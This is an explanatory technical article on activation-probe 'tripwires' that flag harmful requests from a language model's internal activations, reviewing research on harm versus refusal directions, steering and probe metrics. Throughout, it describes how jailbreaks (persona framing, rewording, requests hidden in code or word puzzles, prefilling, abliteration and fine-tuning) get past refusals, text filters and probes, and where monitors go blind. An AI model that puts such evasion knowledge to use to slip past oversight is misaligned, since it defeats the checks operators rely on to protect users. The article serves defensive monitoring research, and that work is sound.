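# Using a model's internal recognition of harm as a tripwire independent of its outputs

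## What an internal tripwire reads and why anyone wants one

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to refuse requests for harmful help. A model sometimes complies with such a request even though the numbers it computes while processing it resemble those it computes for requests it refuses. An internal tripwire uses a small classifier to turn these numbers into a score. A score above a set level triggers a preset response, such as blocking the reply, passing the case to a check that uses more compute, or sending it to a human reviewer.

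*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) records a case of this kind. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was given a badly misspelt request for an article in which scientists predict a massive earthquake in Tokyo. It wrote the article, under a headline that began with "BREAKING". Yet the request set off Latent Guard, a detector proposed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Latent Guard compares the model's internal numbers for a new request with two averages, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it answered. The earthquake request fell far enough on the harmful side to set off the detector.

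It also set off Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that receives only the text, so looking inside the model added nothing in this case. When Google's Gemma-3-12B received a request disguised by an opening line about effective fraud prevention, it replied with common ways to fabricate invoices, and no detector in the comparison went off. On each of three models, between 366 and 568 of 750 harmful requests with a persuasive framing got an answer and set off neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3.

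### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. It then revises each list through a series of layers, drawing on the lists of the tokens before it, so later tokens' lists come to carry information about earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3-8B, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 50-token request produces 1,600 activations before the model starts its reply.

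Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of the user's instruction is the first whose activations can reflect the whole request. The chat software then inserts a few fixed tokens to open the assistant's turn, and the final layer at the last of these determines the first token of the reply. Zhao and colleagues read activations at both the last instruction token and the last inserted token, and Mishra and colleagues followed them.

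### From an activation to a score

A tripwire reads a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a layer contains information about some factor, in this case harmfulness. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they fitted one separately to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it.

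A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, then adds the products and the bias to get a total, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a value between 0 and 1. If that value exceeds a threshold, the alarm fires.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe has weights (1.5, −0.5, 2) and bias −2. The products are 3, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 4.5. Adding the bias gives 2.5, and the sigmoid of 2.5 is about 0.92, so the alarm fires at a threshold of 0.9. A second request with the activation (0.5, 1, 1) gives 0.75 − 0.5 + 2 − 2 = 0.25, for a score of about 0.56. The alarm does not fire at 0.9, though it would at 0.5. Someone has to choose the threshold separately from the probe's weights and bias.

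A developer runs many labelled requests through the model, stores the activations, and uses an optimiser to adjust the weights and bias until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the model itself. A score of 0.92 can be read as a 92 per cent chance of harm only if the request resembles the training examples, and even then the estimate may be inaccurate.

The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the weighted sum measures how far an activation lies along it. A cruder way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation of harmless requests from the average of harmful ones. Researchers usually compute what they call the harmfulness direction this way. With about 100 training examples per class, Mishra and colleagues found that the trained probe's direction and the subtracted one were almost identical at the end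 of the instruction (a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical directions).

Real prompts have many tokens, so the designer must also choose which activations to score. Latent Guard uses a single position. In Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that averaging over the whole prompt worked poorly on long inputs, where the rest of the text dilutes a short dangerous passage. They instead score every token, smooth the scores along the text and keep the highest value.

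### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tries a tripwire on 1,100 labelled requests and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Alarm fires | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which the alarm fires, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests on which it does not fire, here 30 of 100, or 30 per cent. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false positives, and this can be a bad trade-off when harmful and legitimate requests concern the same material. Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines this problem.

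A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If two harmful requests score 0.92 and 0.60, and three harmless ones score 0.65, 0.56 and 0.30, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it can overstate how well a probe works as an alarm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested a linear probe that reached an AUROC of 0.91 on indirectly worded harmful requests. At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 per cent of ordinary chat prompts, the same probe caught 43 per cent of the harmful requests.

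### What "independent of its outputs" means

The scores in the three-number example depend only on an activation, some weights and a bias, not on whether the model goes on to refuse or how it words the reply. Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, but the probe's score for that prompt stays the same.

That score also doesn't depend on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This is part of the appeal for people who worry about deception. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) notes that an activation monitor may help even when a model puts none of its misbehaviour into words. The paper also questions whether a monitor always needs the activations from the original run. Activations from rerunning the model on the finished text may sometimes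 work as well.

An alarm that is independent in this mechanical sense can still make the same mistakes as the model. Its score can reflect either a judgment of the request or the model's plan to refuse, and a probe that mostly detects the plan will not fire when the model is about to comply. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a harmless prompt asking for four synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the instruction, presumably because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the false alarm came only at the last token before the reply, where the score reflected the refusal. The probe's position matters because, as Zhao and colleagues reported, models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

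When researchers say that a model "recognises" harm or "believes" a request to be harmful, they mean that a classifier can detect a signal in the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues define the belief by whether an activation falls in the cluster for refused harmful instructions or the one for accepted harmless ones. Such a signal doesn't show that the model is aware of anything, or even that it uses the signal. Alain and Bengio found that the random, untrained layers of a digit-recognition network already cut a probe's error from 8 per cent to 2. To learn whether a model's behaviour depends on a direction in its activations, an experimenter has to change the activations along that direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

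### Reading the prompt and reading the reply

A probe on the prompt produces a score before the model writes anything, so the system can stop a request outright. Zhao and colleagues described their detector as a guard that cuts off the response if the input looks unsafe. Cunningham and colleagues also used only prompts, partly because input makes up the vast majority of the tokens that a deployed model processes.

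But the model also computes activations for every token it writes, and a probe can score those during the reply. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the best argument for doing so. They measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B before and during its replies to successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was supposed to refuse. Persona prompts, which cast the model as a character, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. Prompts that reworded the request removed the harm signal, while some refusal signal remained. Hiding a request in computer code suppressed both signals and produced activations close to those of harmless prompts.

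Once the model was writing, its replies to persona and reworded prompts now looked like any other harmful text. Its replies to the code prompts gave a weaker signal but were still distinct from harmless ones. A prompt-side probe would have had little signal to detect on two of these attacks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that uses the signal from the reply and halts generation when it fires. Its targets include prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

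Reading activations during the reply makes the probe partly dependent on the model's output. The activation for each word depends on the words the model has already produced, so a different reply gets a different score. The probe can still fire without the model refusing or admitting anything. But by then the model has written part of the harmful text, and a service that displays text as the model writes it may already have shown that part to the user.

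### Why refusals and text filters leave room for it

People want a tripwire against misuse mainly because refusal training doesn't work reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the view that current training methods are not robust enough. Ordinary rewording is enough to show the weakness. Karne prepared 647 harmful requests in three wordings each, all with the same aim. In the rewriting instructions, the example is theft from an elderly woman. The indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take financial advantage of a neighbour, the direct one asks how to take her money without her realising, and the blunt one demands a foolproof plan to rob her. Given eight tries at each request, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

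To test whether an indirect request is a milder one that deserves an answer, Karne graded the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of these, two separate automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

Filters that read text have a similar weakness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 per cent of the blunt versions and 15 per cent of the indirect ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore recommends activation monitors as an additional layer, which in many cases should be harder to bypass because they are tied to the model's own computation. For example, a model that gives a useful answer to an encoded request must have decoded it somewhere along the way, and its activations should show the result, while a filter that cannot decode the request has no readable content to classify. In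 principle the text contains all the information in the activations, but the model's layers put it in a more usable form, as Alain and Bengio argued for neural networks in general.

The argument is weaker when a disguise also makes the request seem milder to the model. Karne's linear probe on Gemma's activations flagged 94 per cent of the blunt requests and 43 per cent of the indirect ones. The probe did better than Llama Guard 3, but two of the other text filters in the study caught more of the indirect requests.

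A probe also needs much less computation than a filter that is itself a language model. Such a filter must process all the text again, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25 per cent to computing costs. A probe reuses activations that the model has to compute anyway. For Llama-3-8B, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for the model. An operator can therefore run the probe on every request and keep the checks that need more computation for the few requests that score high.

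## Experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations for the two sets of instructions, at the tokens that the chat template inserts after the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction. Removing this direction from a model's activations largely stopped it from refusing harmful instructions, and adding the direction made it refuse even harmless ones.

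Let x be an activation and r the direction, scaled to length 1. Adding the direction, which researchers call steering, gives x + αr, where α sets the strength. Removing it gives x − (x·r)r, where x·r measures how far x lies along r. For example, if x is (3, 1) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then x·r is 2.6, and removal leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction after its effect and left open what it represented. Many researchers assumed that it represented harmfulness and, as Zhao and colleagues describe, used an activation's similarity to it to predict whether a prompt was harmful. If that assumption were right, an internal tripwire would be of little use against jailbreaks, because anything that lowered this similarity enough to prevent a refusal would also lower the tripwire's score.

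### Four groups of instructions

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that deleting the template tokens after an instruction makes a chat model refuse far fewer harmful instructions. Refusal therefore seemed to form at those tokens, after the model had processed the request. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the template, in chat versions of Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

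An ordinary sample of prompts can't separate harm from refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The team therefore sorted plain instructions, without any jailbreak wording, into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The activations for refused harmful instructions and answered harmless ones served as two reference clusters. The team then checked which cluster the model's mistakes fell closer to. An answered harmful instruction should lie near the refused harmful ones if activations cluster by harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they cluster by whether the model refused.

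| Model's mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful instruction | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Refused a harmless instruction | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, both kinds of mistake tended to cluster with instructions of the same harmfulness. By the end of the template, they clustered with instructions the model had treated the same way. The team repeated the measurement at neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all the models only at the last instruction token.

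Zhao and colleagues themselves pointed out a gap in this argument. The clusters at the end of the template might still reflect harmfulness if the model had misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. A harmful request misjudged as harmless would then cluster with the harmless ones, and the model would answer it.

Activations may also cluster by the style of the dataset, because harmful instructions often come from one collection and harmless ones from another. Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca usually don't. A classifier that looks only at the final punctuation separates the two almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before measuring anything. A probe that reads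 the last token of the instruction is particularly exposed to this kind of error. Shared vocabulary is harder to remove. The forum post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* suggests having a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning.

### Steering and the reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues then used steering, because clustering alone could not show what the two positions encode. They took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions by counting refusals.

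The team therefore designed a "reply inversion task". The prompt states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. It therefore has to report harm with a word of agreement, and harmlessness with a word that sounds like a refusal.

Without steering, the model answers "No" about the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The unsteered model answers "Certainly" about a bomb, and either steering against the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes that answer to "No".

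The harmfulness direction thus makes a model refuse an innocent request in ordinary chat and say "Certainly" in the inversion task. A direction that only promoted a fixed set of words could not do both. The harmfulness direction seems to act on an assessment of harm that the model then uses as the prompt requires. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that recognising harm is separate from refusing it.

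The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because this direction apparently pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request. It changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No". The answer about the cake stayed "No", which Zhao and colleagues read as a sign that the model's judgement had not changed, but the push would produce that answer even if the judgement had changed.

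A reader of the team's forum summary raised a related objection. In the first steering experiment, "refusal rate" meant the share of replies containing stock phrases such as "Sorry". In the inversion task, it seemed to mean the share of replies that were "No". But "No" answers the question, while a true refusal would decline to answer it. The reader thought this might undermine the claim that the refusal direction produces refusals, though not the result for the harmfulness direction.

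The authors confirmed that the figure showed the rate of "No" answers. They said the direction is named for its function, which is to bring out words that mean refusal in context, and that this may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected a mixture of replies if the prompt did not demand one of two words, with some declining to answer and others amounting to "No". This is another reason to place a probe at the end of the instruction, because a probe at the end of the template may largely be reading which words the model is about to produce.

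### Repetitions in other models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the inversion experiment and found that adding the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent from Llama-3.1-8B. This confirms a causal effect in newer models, though most replies did not change. The percentages also depend on how much of the direction the experimenter adds, so they don't measure how much a model relies on it in normal use.

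The same work also reports this separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. At the instruction token, the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts lay five standard deviations apart, so the two groups barely overlapped. The harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examined whether refusal uses the harm signal in four models. In OLMo, interventions showed that refusal depended on the signal. In GPT-OSS, the evidence for this was only correlational. Refusal in a third model drew on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. The models also differed in how early refusal was determined and whether it could still be reversed. A developer therefore can't assume that a harm probe reads the same signal that triggers refusals, and would have to test this on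 the specific model.

How well a probe can separate harm from refusal also depends on the layer it reads. Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in five model families, including Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 72 billion. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. At layer 12, the harm and refusal directions from both the prompt and the reply lay along roughly one axis. A probe there can hardly detect harm without also detecting refusal, however carefully its developer labels the training data. By layer 27, the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, while the harm directions from the prompt and the reply still pointed the same way.

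*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied attacks spread over several messages. Directions from the instruction tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations better in most settings than directions from the tokens after them, and were more consistent across layers. The two kinds of direction were only weakly similar. The comparison is looser than Zhao and colleagues' because the second kind of direction distinguished successful from failed attacks, which only partly overlaps with refusal. The paper therefore calls the two representations "partially distinct".

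### How much a low cosine shows

A small cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions is weak evidence that the two are separate, although several of these papers offer it as such. Most directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and two random ones typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A value of 0.1 or 0.16 is therefore more overlap than chance would give.

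Perpendicular directions don't have to carry different information either. In each of four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer computed two directions from the same layer. One used the highest value that each component of the activation reached anywhere in the prompt. The other used the activation at the last token of the template, as Arditi and colleagues had done to find the refusal direction. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of roughly 0.3. Each still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones when applied to the activations used to compute the other, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

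Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds depends on how one reads the activations, and is not a unique feature of the model. This weakens the geometric argument of Zhao and colleagues, whose two directions also came from different tokens, so part of the angle between them may reflect the change of position. Chua and colleagues found that in late layers the harm directions stayed aligned across positions while harm and refusal did not, which helps address this concern.

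Directions that point different ways can also have almost the same effect on behaviour. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Some concerned crime or hate speech, and others concerned incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

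Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma, Llama and Qwen models along each direction, using 200 prompts divided equally among refused harmful, answered harmful, refused harmless and answered harmless ones. Every direction raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, in nearly the same proportion. The directions differed in how they made the models refuse. Some produced a statement of policy, and others a request for clarification or a soft deflection.

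Removing directions revealed a larger difference. With the safety direction gone, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the non-safety categories. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had already used a gradient-based search to find several refusal directions that work independently of each other. A model can evidently have more than one mechanism for refusing, which the single-direction account left out.

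The angle between two directions is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects harm rather than refusal, unless the effect of each direction is also tested. None of this overturns the reply inversion result, in which the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects on the same question.

### The harm signal after refusal fails

A tripwire depends on the harm signal surviving when a model complies. Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes (strings of characters appended to the request), persuasion, and prompt templates. Refusal scores were low overall. Harmfulness scores stayed high for some of the jailbreaks, but the others showed no clear signal. In their slides, they state that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse, which is a broader claim than the scores support.

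Chua and colleagues' later results fit the narrower version, because the harm signal survived their persona prompts but not their reworded ones. Some refusal signal even survived the reworded prompts, which fits poorly with the idea that jailbreaks work mainly by suppressing refusal. Which signal survives seems to depend on the attack, and perhaps on the model.

Deliberately removing refusal gives a cleaner test. Volunteers have published "abliterated" versions of many open models, with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues permanently removed from the weights. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions in base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of four small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). The AUROCs for the abliterated versions were within 0.003 of those for their instruction-tuned counterparts. Directions fitted on the instruction-tuned versions also worked almost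 as well on the abliterated ones, so an existing probe would still have ranked prompts about as well after refusal was removed.

The signal was nearly as strong in the base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. This supports the view that it doesn't come from refusal training. But the probe may only be detecting topic. A base model has to represent what a text is about in order to predict the next word, so a probe could distinguish text about bombs from text about cakes even if the model doesn't treat either as wrong.

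*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* took harmfulness directions from successive training versions of OLMo and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, while those from any version after the start of assistant training had much stronger effects. Pretraining seems to produce something like a harmfulness direction, which later training either reshapes or connects more firmly to behaviour. The post is explicitly exploratory and covers one model.

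Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and tested them. The models' behaviour reversed, but their internal belief of harmfulness barely changed. This matters to anyone who releases a model's weights or sells fine-tuning, since a customer can remove refusals with modest training. The training here only rewarded compliance, so unlike training against a probe, it put no pressure on the models to lose the harm signal.

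### One kind of harm or several

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. This suggests that a model may not represent all harm in the same way, even though one can compute a single harmfulness direction. A probe trained mainly on one category could therefore be poor at detecting harm in others, even if the model represents all of them.

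A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, goes further and suggests that physical harm, disinformation, privacy violations and fraud might have no common axis at all. The apparent single harmfulness direction would then come from confusing a text's register (its tone and style) with its content. The post offers this only as a possibility. Its own direction came from 15 pairs of refusing and complying phrases, so it captures how refusals sound and is a poor guide to how models represent the content of requests.

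Some of Llorente-Saguer's results count against the strong version. A direction fitted on AdvBench also worked on two other collections of harmful prompts. When Llorente-Saguer removed the main direction and fitted a new one in what remained, the average AUROC fell to about 0.60, and in two of the four models it was close to chance. If the categories shared no axis, removing one direction should have lowered the AUROC less. But all of these collections contain fairly blunt requests in English, and they may share a style as well as a subject.

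Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests how both findings could be true. The researchers broke the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, into features that each respond to a recognisable topic or function. They traced how these features affected one another on individual prompts, then checked the results by suppressing or boosting particular features. They found that features for specific kinds of harm fed into a more general feature for harmful requests. On their account, pretraining produced the specific features and later training gathered them into the general one.

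If that holds more widely, a probe that relies on the general signal will do worst on kinds of harm that the later training did not cover. The specific features might still be there, but a developer would need examples of those harms to train a probe that uses them.

### From small open models to frontier ones

Experimenters use open models because steering requires access to the activations, and small ones because they need little hardware. Since the original experiments by Zhao and colleagues, researchers have found the separation in models from several developers, ranging from under 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and in at least one model that reasons before answering. Larger models trained in similar ways therefore probably have some separable harm signal too. Chua and colleagues found that the most suitable layers were at similar relative depths in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter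 versions of Llama.

The details carry over less reliably, even between closely related models. In three of the four families that Llorente-Saguer tested, a harm direction from the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated the direction by 73 degrees. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the base model's direction caught about 18 per cent of harmful prompts, while a newly fitted direction caught 75 per cent. A developer who updates a model without refitting its probe could lose most of the probe's ability to detect harmful prompts without noticing.

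Greater ability might also change how often models comply with requests they recognise as harmful. Before any extra training, requests hidden in code succeeded 35 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 69 per cent on the 70-billion-parameter version. Chua and colleagues suggest that larger models comply more because they understand adversarial prompts better. A model that is better at decoding a disguised request might also be better at recognising the harm in it, which would give a tripwire a stronger signal to detect. Or it might decode the request as a technical exercise and produce no stronger harm signal. We can't determine which from the small models. Chua and colleagues did not test closed models, because their method needs access to the weights.

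### Harm that the model has not recognised

The clearest known case of a model starting a harmful answer before recognising the harm also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied a jailbreak that hid the subject of the request in a word puzzle. The model worked out the pieces of the answer separately and combined them only in its output, so its activations did not represent the dangerous subject as a whole beforehand. The features for harmful requests became active only after the model had begun to give instructions. It then finished the sentence, apparently because of a strong tendency to keep the text grammatical, and refused at the start of the next one.

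In this case, a probe on the prompt would have detected nothing, and a probe on the reply could have fired only after the instructions had begun. The study rests on too few prompts to show how common the failure is, and it reports that its tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It does show that the failure happens in a commercial model and that the harm signal can arrive after the first harmful words.

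Chua and colleagues ran into the same limit when they trained Llama-3.1-8B so that its harm and refusal signals would rise together, in the hope that recognising harm would reliably lead to a refusal. The success rate of reworded attacks fell from 47 per cent to 6, but for requests hidden in code it fell only from 35 per cent to 29. The code requests had produced almost no activation of either signal, so the training had very little to strengthen.

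The coupling of the two signals may not explain the contrast. Ordinary refusal training on the same data cut the success rate of reworded attacks to 5 per cent but left that of code attacks at 46 per cent. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the coupled training did better against code attacks, cutting their success rate from 69 per cent to 24 per cent. But in the smaller models, code requests stayed close to harmless ones even after training. Chua and colleagues list as an open problem cases where a model internally treats both the request and its own reply as harmless.

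Such a case limits any tripwire that relies on the model's own recognition. A better classifier helps when the signal is faint or lies along a direction that the training examples did not cover, but it can't recover a distinction that the model never computed. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because when a harmful request produces the same activations as harmless ones, any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag them.

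## What an internal alarm can add in principle

For harm that a model does register, the value of an alarm depends on what the model was going to do anyway. Recognition and refusal together give four cases:

| What the model does | Typical request | Alarm on recognition alone | Alarm on recognition plus compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm, refuses | A blunt request for bomb instructions | Fires | Silent |
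| Recognises harm, answers | A persona jailbreak that leaves the harm signal in place | Fires | Fires |
| Recognises no harm, refuses | A harmless request that the model refuses by mistake | Silent | Silent |
| Recognises no harm, answers | Ordinary requests, and harmful ones in an effective disguise | Silent | Silent |

In the top row, an alarm on recognition fires even though the model has behaved correctly. Recognition with compliance is the revealing case, because refusal has failed but the signal that should have triggered it is still present.

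Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests (the counts are invented). It recognises the harm in 900, of which it refuses 800 and answers 100. It doesn't recognise the harm in the other 100, of which it refuses 20 and answers 80. An alarm on recognition fires on 900 requests, a detection rate of 90 per cent, but the model would have refused 800 of those anyway. Without the alarm, it would answer 180 harmful requests. The alarm stops 100 of these, or 56 per cent.

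If the alarm fires only when the model also complies, reviewers don't have to read the 800 refused requests, but they lose some useful warnings. They get no alert before an attempt succeeds, even though a user with many refusals may be rewording a request until one version works, and a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on the next try.

The alarm also needs a way to tell whether the model is complying. The operator can wait for the reply, which makes the alarm depend on the output again, or use the refusal signal in the activations, which can mislead. Chua and colleagues found that while Llama-3.1-8B was writing its answers to persona and reworded jailbreaks, its refusal signal rose strongly along with its harm signal, but it kept answering. A rule that took a strong refusal signal as proof of a refusal would not have triggered the alarm.

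Both alarms miss the cases in the bottom row. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, a 2026 paper on deception probes, describes an extreme version of this, a "fanatic" that sees nothing wrong in what it does, and contrasts it with a "liar" that acts against its own assessment.

### What the text already contains

It is tempting to think of activations as private information that no reader of the text could have. For a model with fixed weights this is wrong, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows with a short proof of

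I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Y is the outcome the monitor has to predict, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model will comply. A is the activation, and O is everything a text monitor can observe at that moment. I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given". The expression therefore measures how much, on average, learning the activation reduces uncertainty about the outcome when everything in O is already known.

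The proof relies on the model computing A from O by a fixed calculation, A = f(O). O determines A, so once O is known, learning A removes no further uncertainty. Any alarm rule h(A) is also a rule on the text, h(f(O)). The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe, and may be better because a model's layers can discard information.

The catch is in "best possible". Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal observer with one who can use only a given family of predictors, V. They defined the usable information in an input X about an outcome Y as

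I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

A predictor's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve with X as input, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest with no input.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful. A predictor that can't see a request can do no better than give "harmful" and "harmless" a probability of 50 per cent each, for a penalty of 1 bit. If the requests arrive in a code that a small text classifier can't read, the classifier does no better, so the text holds 0 bits of usable information for it. The model, however, decodes the requests in its middle layers. If a linear probe there always gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, its penalty is 0.15 bits, so the activations hold 0.85 bits of usable information for the probe. Only computation separates the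 activations from the text. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages, which are as informative as the plain text only to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power.

A probe's advantage is always relative to a particular text monitor, and it should shrink as that monitor gets more capable. In the limiting case, the monitor is a copy of the monitored model. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of monitors that read a model's written reasoning by two terms: the "information gap", a failure to predict the model's output from the text, and the "elicitation error", a failure to judge that output correctly. A monitor that uses the monitored model itself has no information gap. It can repeat every calculation behind the activations, but this takes about as much compute as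 running the model twice, so the probe's remaining advantage is mostly that it needs much less compute.

Whether this helps at realistic sizes has to be tested. In Gao's audit, activations clearly improved detection in two of four settings. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a direct way to measure the gain. An experimenter trains one probe on baseline features plus the activations and another on the baseline alone, then subtracts the second result from the first. For a tripwire, the natural baseline is what the text classifier already provides.

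Comparing a probe with a weak baseline can make the probe look more useful than it is. In tests where models had to verify answers, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the probes' advantage was already present in the output margin, the gap between the model's scores for its possible replies. The models had mostly been putting the cut-off in the wrong place, which could be corrected without access to activations. Beyond any such correction, the activations added 0.008 to 0.076 AUROC.

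### When the monitor lacks part of the text

If O omits some of the text the model received, the equation no longer applies. For example, a filter that gets only the latest message lacks the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions and any web page the model has just retrieved, all of which affect the activations.

Anwar and colleagues proved that adding the written reasoning Z to the prompt X raises the accuracy of an ideal monitor by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information Z adds about the outcome Y when X is already known, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The same reasoning applies to an activation that carries traces of text the monitor hasn't seen. If the activation adds 0.02 nats about the outcome, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. An operator could also consider whether it would be simpler to give the text filter the missing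 text.

Some models carry out reasoning steps in their activations without putting them into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) includes such models and points out that a language model reading the written reasoning can detect reliance on a planted hint only if some evidence of that reliance appears in the text. But if the unwritten steps involve no random choices, the prompt still determines them, and the equation still holds. Anyone who can redo the computation, which in practice means anyone who can run the model, can recover the information from the prompt.

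The same goes for questions about what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, asked models multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept those that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. It then added a hint that pressed the model towards a different letter, and counted answers that followed the hint as deceptive. Another model might give the same answer sincerely, so the transcript alone can't show whether the answer is deceptive. A monitor that could query the model in a neutral setting could tell, but an outside text classifier can't, and here a probe has a real advantage over it.

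### Whose judgement the probe reads

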